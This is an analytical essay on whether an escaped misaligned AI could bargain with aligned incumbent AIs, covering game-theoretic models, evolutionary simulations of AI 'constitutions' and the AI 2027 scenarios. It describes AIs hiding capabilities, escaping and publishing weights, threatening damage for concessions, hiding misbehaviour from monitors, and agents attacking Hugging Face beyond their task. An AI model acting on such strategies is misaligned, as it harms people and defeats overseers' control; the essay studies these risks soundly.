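Two sides that disagree about the AI's strength may not reach a settlement, even if both would lose something by fighting. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 15 per cent chance of winning, while the incumbents still put that chance at 2 per cent. The AI wants a share of at least 14 per cent and the incumbents will give at most 12, so they fight. In general, a settlement is impossible if the AI's estimate of p exceeds the incumbents' by c1 + c2 or more, which is 11 percentage points here.

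Showing evidence could bring the estimates closer together, but it can also destroy the strength it is meant to prove. If the AI reveals a secret software flaw or the location of a pathogen it keeps, the incumbents can fix the flaw or destroy the pathogen. The incumbents may not want to reveal how they detect intruders either.

The AI also has a reason to mislead people. While it is hiding, it wants to look weak or harmless, but once it is bargaining, it wants to look dangerous. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models the hiding case. In the model, if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs aren't too common, every highly capable AI hides its ability as long as it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so. That includes aligned AIs that value continuing to operate, so hiding ability doesn't prove that an AI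 is misaligned.

### Why a growing incumbent may break its promise

Suppose the two sides agree on the numbers and settle on 5 per cent for the AI. Ten years later, the incumbents have grown and built better defences. The AI's chance of winning has fallen to 0.1 per cent, and the incumbents would lose only 0.5 per cent from the fighting itself, so they would now give up at most 0.6 per cent to avoid a fight. They would have about 99.4 per cent if they broke their promise, compared with 95 per cent if they kept it.

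If the AI can foresee this, it may not sign. It could expect 1 per cent by fighting today, so it won't accept less, but the incumbents will later tolerate at most 0.6 per cent. No share can therefore satisfy both sides at both dates, as a lasting settlement must. So an AI that cares mainly about the long run attacks now, even though both sides would have been better off with a 5 per cent deal that the incumbents were certain to keep.

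Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, treat this as a general cause of war, because a side that is gaining power can't credibly promise to respect today's terms once it is stronger, so the other side may attack while it still can. Mohseni cites the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argues that both such commitment problems and failures of information are unusually likely between humans and AI.

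An aligned AI's honesty doesn't guarantee that it will keep a deal with a misaligned AI. It may sincerely intend to keep its word, but it works for people who can change their minds or lose an election. If it accepts correction, they or their successors can order it to break the deal.

The incumbents have some reasons to keep a promise that has become inconvenient. Other AIs might refuse to negotiate with them if they broke it, and companies might worry that a government that cancelled one owner's property rights could cancel theirs too. These reasons are strongest when the promised share is small. Incumbents might honour a grant of a few thousand chips indefinitely but find it hard to leave a twentieth of an enormous economy to an AI that could no longer hurt them.

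### Does paying one threat invite others?

In the worked example, the incumbents lose 12 per cent on average if they fight, counting both the damage and the chance of defeat. Conceding 5 per cent to avoid the fight leaves them better off if no other AI makes the same threat. But if two more AIs learn from this that weapons win concessions, and each also gets 5 per cent, the incumbents give up 15 per cent in total. They would have lost less by fighting the first AI, provided that this discouraged the others.

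The incumbents could base their offer on what an AI could gain by fighting and ignore the damage it could do. Here that would mean offering slightly more than 1 per cent. An AI that doubled its stock of weapons would get no more, and one that attacked after receiving the offer would make itself slightly worse off. The policy works only if the AI believes the incumbents would rather suffer the damage than raise their offer. It fails against an AI that has already committed itself to attacking unless it gets half of everything. Christiano's list of ways that copying a rival's strategy can fail includes a similar threat.

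Incumbents could bargain with a misaligned AI without rewarding threats, for example by offering a small, closely watched allowance of computing power to any AI that came forward and identified all its copies. If this encouraged other AIs to come forward, the incumbents might welcome it. They would still have to check that the AI hadn't hidden any copies, and an AI with large ambitions might find the offer too small.

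No one knows how strongly a deal with one misaligned AI would encourage other AIs. That depends on whether they would hear about it and whether new misaligned AIs keep appearing afterward.

### Three fictional settlements

Three fictional scenarios, written to explore assumptions, describe deals between aligned and misaligned AIs. They can show what a deal might require, but they aren't evidence that anyone would reach one.

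The first is the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The American company OpenBrain has half of the world's AI computing power, five times as much as its Chinese competitor. Its AI, Safer-4, is aligned, while China's DeepCent-2 is misaligned. Chinese leaders trust DeepCent-2 and have built it into their armed forces, but in July 2028 it secretly offers to betray them.

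Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth, so it agrees to let the Americans replace the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more of those resources. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells its own side that the deal is an ordinary peace treaty.

Neither AI trusts the other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, whose highest priority is to enforce the treaty regardless of later orders or retraining. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries replace their old chips with these at the same pace. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run Consensus-1, anyone who wanted to attack would first have to win a civil war at home.

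DeepCent-2 can get these terms because it starts with a great power's data centres, factories and weapons. A newcomer running on scattered machines would have no comparable stock of chips to convert, so it would have much less to offer in exchange for a treaty. The scenario is therefore closer to a settlement between two incumbents, one of which turns out to be misaligned.

The second scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), leaves the misaligned side less secure. Agent-4, a misaligned American AI, escapes and publishes its own weights. More than a dozen countries run it, and it gains control of some of their weapons. Agent-4 works with Deep-2, a misaligned AI inside China's leading AI company, but the United States has more computing power and an aligned AI, Elara-3. The misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over the world at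 10 per cent and expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves.

Yet Deep-2 and Agent-4 get three quarters of space, with 50 per cent going to Deep-2 and 25 per cent to Agent-4. Elara-3 gets the remaining 25 per cent and keeps Earth for the people it serves. In Fearon's formula, if Deep-2 and Agent-4 had a 10 per cent chance of winning a fight, the incumbents would give up 75 per cent only if fighting would do them damage worth at least 65 per cent of everything at stake.

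The scenario's explanation is that Elara-3, like the people it represents, prefers a guaranteed small share to a gamble in which it could lose everything. If the war did no damage, this preference would require those people to value Earth and a quarter of space at least 90 per cent as much as Earth and all of space. If the war halved the value of what they won, the figure would drop to 45 per cent. People who care mostly about Earth might well value the smaller share that highly.

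But this explains only why Elara-3 might accept the deal, not why the other two got so much. Their alternative was a one-in-ten chance of winning, so they should have accepted far less than 75 per cent. The scenario assumes that the weaker side gets a share near the top of the range both sides would accept. A tougher negotiator in Elara-3's position could have kept most of space.

Enforcement is also disruptive at first, because making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, people shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Inspectors watch the data centres, intelligence agencies look for hidden ones, and the United States carries out mass surveillance to check that Agent-4 isn't making more biological weapons. Tamper-resistant devices that show whether a server is training AI then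 let people restore the connections, and the data centres gradually come back online. The scenario's author also finds it plausible that the deal would collapse into a world war. He says it is hard to predict which outcome is more likely, and that he chose the one where the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the project, comments that the United States might simply have kept racing and won everything.

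The third scenario comes closest to the case of a newcomer facing aligned incumbents. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, Ånestrand (2025) imagines rogue AIs multiplying from mid-2026 and reaching about 1.7 million a year later. Agent-4 then escapes and builds a more capable successor, Agent-5. The United States and China respond by jointly developing an aligned superintelligence, again called Consensus-1, and secure hardware meant to cut rogue AIs off from computing power. The two countries hold far more resources than Agent-5, but both sides fear mutual destruction. Agent-5 negotiates for territory in space, and the two countries expand into the solar system, supervised by a superintelligence bound by the treaty.

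This deal depends on Agent-5 still being able to do terrible damage after it loses the contest for resources. If the new hardware had removed that ability, the incumbents would have had little reason to give it anything. Relying on enforcement also looks riskier for Agent-5 than for the misaligned AIs in the other two stories, because its opponents built the AI that is supposed to protect its rights.

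In an earlier post, *What if Agent 4 breaks out*, Ånestrand considered having Agent-4 hide instead, to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of AI chips. He thought Agent-4 might have more reason to seek a deal if its escape was noticed. He was choosing a plot, and says he wasn't trying to work out what is most plausible in that post. The scenario's start date has now passed, but full escape remains hypothetical.

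### Payment in space

All three settlements are easier to imagine because space is vast, nobody owns it yet, and the misaligned AIs have little interest in Earth. Neither side has to give up much that it already uses. A misaligned AI that wanted Earth's factories or electricity would be much harder to satisfy.

But the misaligned AI has to wait for what it was promised, and by the time anyone can settle distant planets, its old weapons may be useless against the incumbents' defences. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 wait and hope that Consensus-1 will give them their shares. They are fairly confident that they built the agreement into Consensus-1's goals, but not certain, because alignment is difficult for them too.

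A commenter on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* said that owning a quarter of space would mean Consensus-1 would stop others from using it, with a robotic police force if necessary. So the shares would last only as long as Consensus-1 was willing and able to enforce them.

All three stories use a Consensus-1, but they aren't independent support for the idea, because the later two branch off from *AI 2027*. The second one's author says he took the device from it, after trying an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, considers a partnership between the American and Chinese AIs in the original scenario implausible because they are so unequal in power and would find it hard to negotiate.

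### Do agreements outlast the leverage behind them?

Mohseni studies whether people can stay better off than they were before AI by bargaining with a far more capable AI that doesn't care about them. In this model, people have leverage if the AI needs something they supply or if they can damage it.

The two sides divide one unit of resources. People get x, and the AI turns the rest into whatever it wants, producing κ for each unit it keeps. If people get enough to go on helping, the AI produces κ(1 − x) under an agreement. If negotiations fail, it keeps everything but works at only a fraction θ of its full productivity, because it has lost their help. The damage people do costs it another fraction γ of its full output. It then gets κ(θ − γ), so it prefers the agreement only if

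x < 1 − θ + γ

The AI's capability, κ, cancels out, so the largest share of resources it would leave people depends on how much it needs them, 1 − θ, and how much of its output they can destroy, γ. If it would lose 30 per cent of its output without them and they could destroy another 5 per cent, it would leave them up to 35 per cent of the resources. Once it no longer needs them, the limit drops to 5 per cent. If its output then grows a hundredfold while the damage they can do stays the same, γ and the limit both fall to 0.05 per cent.

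With θ at 1, this is the upper end of Fearon's range for a weaker side that has no chance of winning. Mohseni extends this by tracking how that limit changes as one side becomes more capable. The agreement can start out generous and shrink to almost nothing without anyone making a mistake. Mohseni assumes that the AI's need for people and people's relative power to hurt it both decline as AI improves, and acknowledges that the model doesn't prove this.

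When the result is applied to two AIs, the incumbents are the strong side and the misaligned AI takes the place of the people. It probably starts with less leverage than people would have, because the incumbents already have capable AIs and hardly need another. Doing useful work wouldn't help it much. Mohseni shows that when several identical suppliers compete, each gets only what it would have had without an agreement, however badly the buyer needs their product. The misaligned AI's leverage would therefore have to come from the damage it could do or from how hard it would be to find.

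A misaligned AI also needs far less than the people in Mohseni's model, who have to keep enough resources to live at least as well as before AI. It may be able to run on a few chips. If the incumbents own ten million chips, an AI limited to 0.05 per cent of that number would still have 5,000. The result is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that the AI could keep a large share of resources than to doubt that it could survive.

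But giving the AI even those 5,000 chips could be dangerous, because it might use them to grow, rearm or help the next escaped AI. Mohseni's model leaves out this risk and counts only the resources the strong side gives up. Incumbents might therefore prefer to remove the AI even when the formula allows a deal, unless they could inspect what it was doing.

The AI's power to do damage might not decline either. A richer civilisation has more to lose, and a pathogen could kill the same proportion of people however rich they became, until they built defences against it. If γ stays at 5 per cent, the limit does too, and the incumbents have a lasting reason to keep their promise, but also a strong reason to find a way to reduce γ.

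Competition among the incumbents could also undermine a deal. Mohseni models AIs that leave some resources to people and AIs that keep everything, where each grows in proportion to what it keeps. The same arithmetic applies to incumbents that have promised 5 per cent of their resources to a misaligned AI. Those that break the promise grow faster unless their expected penalty is at least 5 per cent of their resources. If monitors catch half of them, each one caught has to lose at least a tenth of its resources.

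Goodwill could replace leverage, since people might keep a promise to the AI because they believe in keeping promises or think its welfare matters. Mohseni allows for this kind of care and finds that a strong side with unlimited wants needs to care more and more as it becomes more capable. People whose wants are easier to satisfy could be generous while caring much less.

Another possibility is a legal solution, and Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides gain from continuing to trade. Mohseni answers that these gains disappear once the strong side no longer needs the weak one, and that the law would then need an enforcer to remain binding. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on that AI's aims. Mohseni therefore recommends that people build ways of binding AI to future terms while they can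 still halt its development. The equivalent for a misaligned newcomer would be to help design a Consensus-1 and get it running while the newcomer could still do damage.

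## Would the aligned AIs stay aligned and act together?

The incumbents' lead in resources protects them only while the AIs managing those resources stay aligned and the owners act together. If some of those AIs came to share a misaligned AI's aims, it could use existing data centres and factories without having to fight or bargain with the incumbents, who might not notice any change. The misaligned AI would also gain a great deal if one powerful incumbent found it useful enough to tolerate.

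Even without an attack, alignment could gradually weaken. Developers retrain their models, agents rewrite their own instructions, and companies make more copies of the AIs that earn the most. If AIs that do less for people earn more, they will become more common without anyone planning it.

### When a few defectors can't spread

A population's common behaviour is evolutionarily stable if a few members that behave differently do worse than the rest and so can't displace it. The population then returns to how it was.

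*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) applies this idea to an imaginary economy of AI-run farms. Some farms grow barley and others grow hops, and a barley farm has to trade with a hops farm to make beer. Each farm gives some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Farms that invest more win more of the new farms and pass their principles on to them.

Suppose every farm gives people half its beer, except for a selfish 1 per cent that give nothing. If the other farms still trade with them, the selfish farms can invest twice as much as the rest. They'll make up half of all farms by the time every farm has been replaced about seven times.

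A boycott can reverse this. Let s be the share of beer that aligned farms give to people, and ε the fraction of farms that are selfish. If aligned farms trade only with one another, each finds a partner with probability 1 − ε and keeps 1 − s of its beer. A selfish farm finds a partner with probability ε and keeps everything. The aligned farms expand faster as long as

(1 − s)(1 − ε) > ε

If s is one half, this holds until a third of the farms are selfish. When only 1 per cent are selfish, an aligned farm expands about 50 times as fast as a selfish one.

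The boycott is hard to keep up. Suppose the rule is to trade only with farms that give beer to people. A farm that goes on giving but drops the rule loses nothing, because farms don't check whether their partners follow it, and it can now trade with selfish farms too. Once enough farms have done this, selfish farms can spread. Adding a rule against trading with farms that have dropped the boycott doesn't solve the problem, because nobody enforces that rule either. Chassang proves that no finite series of such rules is evolutionarily stable. A rule that covers itself can be stable. Under such a rule, farms trade only with others whose rules are as strict as their own, including this requirement, so a farm that weakens any part of the rule loses its partners.

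### The farming experiment

Chassang also simulated the economy with an OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, making all the decisions. The simulation ran for 100 rounds with 100 farms, 40 of which changed hands in each round. Every farm had a "constitution", a short list of principles in ordinary language that its trading partner could read.

The constitutions could change after each round. On about a quarter of the farms, the model rewrote one of the farm's principles from scratch, using only that farm's latest results. It then revised every farm's whole list of principles to add useful information, such as which seeds had produced the most. The table gives averages over ten runs for each starting constitution.

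| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to people | Beer given to people | Beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist: give people at least half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer: also refuse partners who don't promise at least 40% | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer: also refuse partners who aren't equally selective | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
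| Pragmatic norm enforcer: relax these rules when others share little | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Every farm started with an instruction to give people half its beer, or nearly always half in the pragmatic case, but none of the four populations came close to that over the whole run. With the first three constitutions, people were getting only about 6 per cent of the beer by the last 20 rounds. Enforcement slowed the decline, but the norm enforcers refused so many trades that people got hardly more beer from them than from the simpler enforcers, and the small difference could easily be chance.

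Farms usually became selfish gradually, as revisions weakened the promise to people, attached conditions to it, merged it with aims about growth, or removed it to make room for notes about seeds. By the end, many farms gave people very little but still refused trades. Incumbents could change in the same way and keep excluding outsiders long after their AIs had stopped serving anyone.

### Why a stable rule collapsed

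The norm enforcers collapsed even though their rule is evolutionarily stable in theory. Evolutionary stability means that a population can recover from one small group of defectors, but in the simulation new defectors kept appearing, and they could accumulate faster than the boycott removed them. Once there are too many defectors, the boycott hurts the farms that enforce it, because they give away half their beer and refuse most of the available partners.

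Chassang calculates what happens in a finite population where such changes are rare but never stop. With ten farms that give away half their beer, a single selfish farm eventually takes over a population of enforcers about 2.6 per cent of the time, while a single enforcer takes over a selfish population about 0.005 per cent of the time. In the long run, the population is therefore selfish about 99.8 per cent of the time.

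But if changes were rare and separate, a large population of enforcers could last for practically any length of time. With 100 farms, the same formula gives a single selfish farm less than one chance in 10¹⁷ of taking over. The simulated farms failed within 100 rounds because the model was rewriting so many constitutions at once, a rate Chassang chose to speed things up and save money. Their failure is a reason for real incumbents to limit how many AIs can change their principles at the same time, and to keep copies of the original principles for comparison.

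The pragmatic constitution is meant to help aligned farms recover after they have lost their majority. In the theoretical version, they behave selfishly while in a minority, so they stop losing ground, and start sharing and excluding others again once they are numerous enough. If they normally give away half, under Chassang's stability result they must wait until they make up at least two thirds of the population. In the simulated version, which was milder, farms gave 30 per cent instead of 50 when a partner didn't promise to share, and dropped most of their trading restrictions when the average farm had given less than 40 per cent in the previous round. This did best of the four, although sharing still declined.

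Aligned AIs that followed such a rule would stop fully serving people whenever they thought they were losing. A misaligned AI could try to convince them that they were losing, and people would find it hard to tell a temporary retreat from a permanent one.

The boycott also works only if farms can recognise a selfish partner. If a fraction h of the aligned farms mistake it for one of their own, a rare selfish farm expands faster than they do when h is greater than 1 − s. Farms that give away half therefore have to catch at least half of a selfish farm's attempts to trade. If they gave away only 5 per cent, catching one attempt in 20 would be enough, so incumbents could much more easily protect a form of alignment that requires them to give away little. Chassang acknowledges that publishing an AI's constitution doesn't prove that the AI follows it. He adds that a boycott can't work if production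 becomes so concentrated that AIs no longer need one another. A boycott would also do little against a misaligned AI that steals computing power instead of buying it.

### Paying AIs to stay aligned

People could also make alignment pay. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model families of AIs that compete to make more copies of themselves. An AI can use all its resources for copying, or it can spend a fraction c of them on helping people. People reward an AI that helps with probability s, and one that doesn't with probability 1 − s. The reward is worth B, as a fraction of the AI's normal resources. Let

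r = 2s − 1

so that r is 1 if people always reward the right AIs and 0 if they are guessing. In normal times, helping people is an advantage only if

rB > c

If an AI loses 10 per cent by helping and people are right 90 per cent of the time, r is 0.8 and the reward has to be more than 12.5 per cent. At exactly 12.5 per cent, the helpful AI ends up with 1 − 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.125, or 1.0125, and the selfish one with 1 + 0.1 × 0.125, which is also 1.0125. If people are right only 60 per cent of the time, the reward has to be more than 50 per cent, and if they are guessing, no reward is large enough.

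Even when rewards are too small to sustain helpful behaviour, some of it can survive because of shocks that make all copies of a model fail at once. If people restart only the copies that have been helping, helpfulness insures the family of copies against these shocks. Suppose there are no rewards in normal times, people judge perfectly which copies have helped, and the AIs can't restart themselves. A family in which no copies help dies out at the first shock, while one in which all of them help grows slowly the rest of the time. If a shock comes in a fraction p of training cycles, and a copy that helps leaves a fraction c fewer successors in a normal cycle, the family grows fastest over the long run when the share that helps is p/c. With p at 5 per cent and c at 10 per cent, that share is half.

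This result depends on people judging well and on the AIs needing people. If people are right 90 per cent of the time, the best share for the AIs falls from 50 to about 38 per cent, and at about 74 per cent accuracy it reaches zero. Once a family can restore its own copies about 53 per cent as well as people can, none of them help, however well people judge.

A family in which half the copies help is still a serious problem for incumbents, because the other half use all their resources to multiply. If such conditions lasted, a large and stable share of the AIs in the incumbents' own data centres would behave selfishly, even if no newcomer got in. Lo and Zhao count what AIs do, not what they want, so their model can't show whether the selfish copies would work together or side with a newcomer.

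Punishment can also fail by being too weak or too harsh. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces an AI's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one AI in ten. Helpful AIs do best only if the penalty cuts a punished AI's copying by about 12 to 56 per cent. A smaller penalty doesn't deter selfish AIs, and a larger one harms misjudged helpful AIs so much that pretending works better than helping. Lo and Zhao cite a similar effect in a 2025 training experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which strong penalties for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning led the model to hide the misbehaviour.

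Firms and governments also have to keep paying for the evaluations. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AIs but only some pay to check them, those who don't pay do better, and in the model the checking eventually disappears. If people gave up both their control over copying and any preference for helpful AIs, the effects of past control would fade. If helping put AIs at a 5 per cent disadvantage in each training cycle, 50 cycles would cut the ratio of fully helpful to fully selfish AIs to about 8 per cent of its starting value.

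Lo and Zhao present these figures as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody has good estimates of the quantities involved. Incumbents who own the data centres can decide which AIs to copy, which gives them more direct control than people have in most of the model, but they would still have to recognise which AIs are aligned.

### Could misaligned AIs keep one another in line?

If people can't make any single AI fully aligned, they might still get good service from several that are misaligned in different ways. For example, two drug companies might each offer doctors an AI adviser. Each adviser scores a treatment by how much it helps the patient, then adds 10 points for its own company's drug and subtracts 10 for its rival's. Neither is aligned with the doctor, but the average of their scores equals the benefit to the patient.

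Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, turn this into a general condition. Let U be how much a user values an outcome, and U₁ to Uₖ how much each of k AIs values it. For every action and every state of the world, some fixed mix of the AIs' values has to come within ε of the user's:

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + constant − U| ≤ ε

The weights w can't be negative. No individual AI has to be close to the user, and the condition becomes easier to meet as people add AIs with different biases.

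One of their results needs hardly any other assumptions. The user tests all the AIs, then uses only the one that serves her best. In equilibrium, meaning that no AI could do better by changing its behaviour alone, she loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly aligned AI. If she were losing more, any of the AIs could get her to choose it by behaving exactly as an aligned one would. At least one AI would prefer that outcome, because a mix of their values is close to hers, so it would make the change.

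They prove similar results for a user who consults all the AIs. If a perfectly aligned AI could lead her to the best action, and the mix matches her values exactly, competition among the AIs also leads her to it. A user who reports her estimates honestly but doesn't always pick the best option can still get close to the best result, under further conditions on what she and the AIs know.

Collina and colleagues tested whether suitable mixes exist by writing 100 variations of a set of instructions and having a language model follow each one. On 1,000 ethical scenarios, the best weighted mix of the 100 versions matched another set of AI judgements with about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single version. On film ratings by real viewers, the improvement was about 75 per cent. Mixes of nine existing models also matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model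 did. In small simulated markets, adding a second AI usually helped the user considerably.

These findings imply that incumbents have some protection against biased advice, but much less if the AIs share a bias. If both medical advisers also add 10 points to any drug when they compare it with surgery, averaging them doesn't remove those points. Then ε is 5, and the doctor can lose up to 10 points. AIs that all wanted more power for AIs would share this kind of bias.

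The AIs in the model also can't take the user's data centre. They can only talk to her, so they influence the outcome through her decisions. The equilibrium only covers what each AI could gain by acting alone, so it doesn't protect her if several agree to serve her badly. Collina and colleagues add that their model assumes the user draws perfect conclusions from what she hears, and that equilibria in games like this are hard to compute.

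### Rival incumbents

The incumbents would probably be competing firms and states. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person or machine causes it. In one of them, automated companies trade more and more with one another and less with anyone else. Each board lets its AI chief executive consult it less often, because consultation is slow and rivals have already cut back. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live, and nobody can stop them.

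In the comments on the post, Paul Christiano didn't see how this could happen if the AIs were aligned. He argued that an aligned company could compete just as hard and still give the proceeds to its shareholders, and that if things were going wrong, its chief executive would explain the problem to the board. He considered it a standard case of misalignment when an AI keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want.

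Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that treating "almost aligned" as "aligned" is dangerous. He pointed out that 0.9999 raised to the millionth power is practically zero. In his story, every board would prefer the others to slow down too, but they fail to agree. He therefore wanted more research on how companies and countries with powerful AI could bargain with one another. Another participant suggested that the disagreement might be about how much work it takes to check an AI's alignment. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, an AI that skips the checks may have been only slightly misaligned already. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the AI, Christiano's description fits better.

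Carl Shulman argued that aligned AIs would warn governments before such a catastrophe, and that the United States, China and a few allies are powerful enough to force companies to slow down and few enough to reach an agreement. He also argued that they could accept a large alignment tax and still stay ahead of smaller competitors. His argument would fail if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it. Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that rival cultures would race each other to human extinction this century, compared with about 3 per cent for a takeover by a single system.

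Shulman's argument is strongest when the danger is obvious and everyone would die. A misaligned AI that is small, hidden or useful to somebody gives governments much less reason to cooperate. One state might protect it because it attacks a rival, or refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres for reasons unrelated to AI. In Chassang's economy, a rare selfish farm can still trade if a tenth of the others are willing to deal with it. It can then invest a fifth as much as an aligned farm that gives away half, so it falls further behind but still has an income. Similarly, a misaligned AI with one protector could last much longer than one that every incumbent was trying to remove, without being any more likely to displace them.

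### One model or many?

If incumbents use different AI models, a misaligned newcomer is more likely to find somewhere to shelter but much less likely to take over. Suppose there are five incumbents, and the newcomer has a 10 per cent chance of turning any particular model against its owner. If the incumbents use five unrelated models, it has a 41 per cent chance of turning at least one, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning all five. If they all use the same model, both chances are 10 per cent.

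Real models are somewhere in between, because developers use similar data and methods and sometimes train one model on another's answers. A shared flaw can also be hard to see. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when agents built on one model all make the same mistake, their agreement can look like independent confirmation. Incumbents that use a model to monitor its own copies could therefore get a falsely reassuring report.

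Harmful instructions can also spread from one agent to another through the messages and files they share.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 influenced one another less directly. Nobody had told them to work together, but some joined in after seeing that others had. According to the published investigations, which Chassang quotes, the agent that started the message board had misunderstood how the test was scored, and later agents accepted its explanation. One agent noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, but continued because the task seemed impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another saw what the others were doing to Hugging Face, judged it clearly unethical and declined to take part.

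An agent that refuses to join in misbehaviour but tells nobody doesn't stop the other agents from taking part. Chassang recommends training AIs to recognise misbehaviour in other AIs, keep the evidence and report it to people, much as civilians can inform the authorities about insurgents. Incumbents with millions of agents would have millions of potential informants, and a misaligned AI would risk exposure each time it tried to recruit one. That would be a large advantage, provided the agents were more inclined to report their peers than to copy them.

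He also suggests holding some capable models back from general use, so that other AIs can't learn to get around them before people need them. This conflicts with Ajeya Cotra's proposal that companies sell any model they use internally.

### How near are present systems to the premise?

OpenAI's account of the July attack shows that at least some of its most capable models fell short of the standard that aligned AIs in control of infrastructure would have to meet. The company's commercial products may behave much better, because their instructions and software made such attacks far rarer in its preliminary experiments. But AIs that ran the world's data centres would have to stay aligned while a hostile AI tried to subvert them. If their good behaviour depended on instructions, an intruder would only have to remove or replace those instructions.
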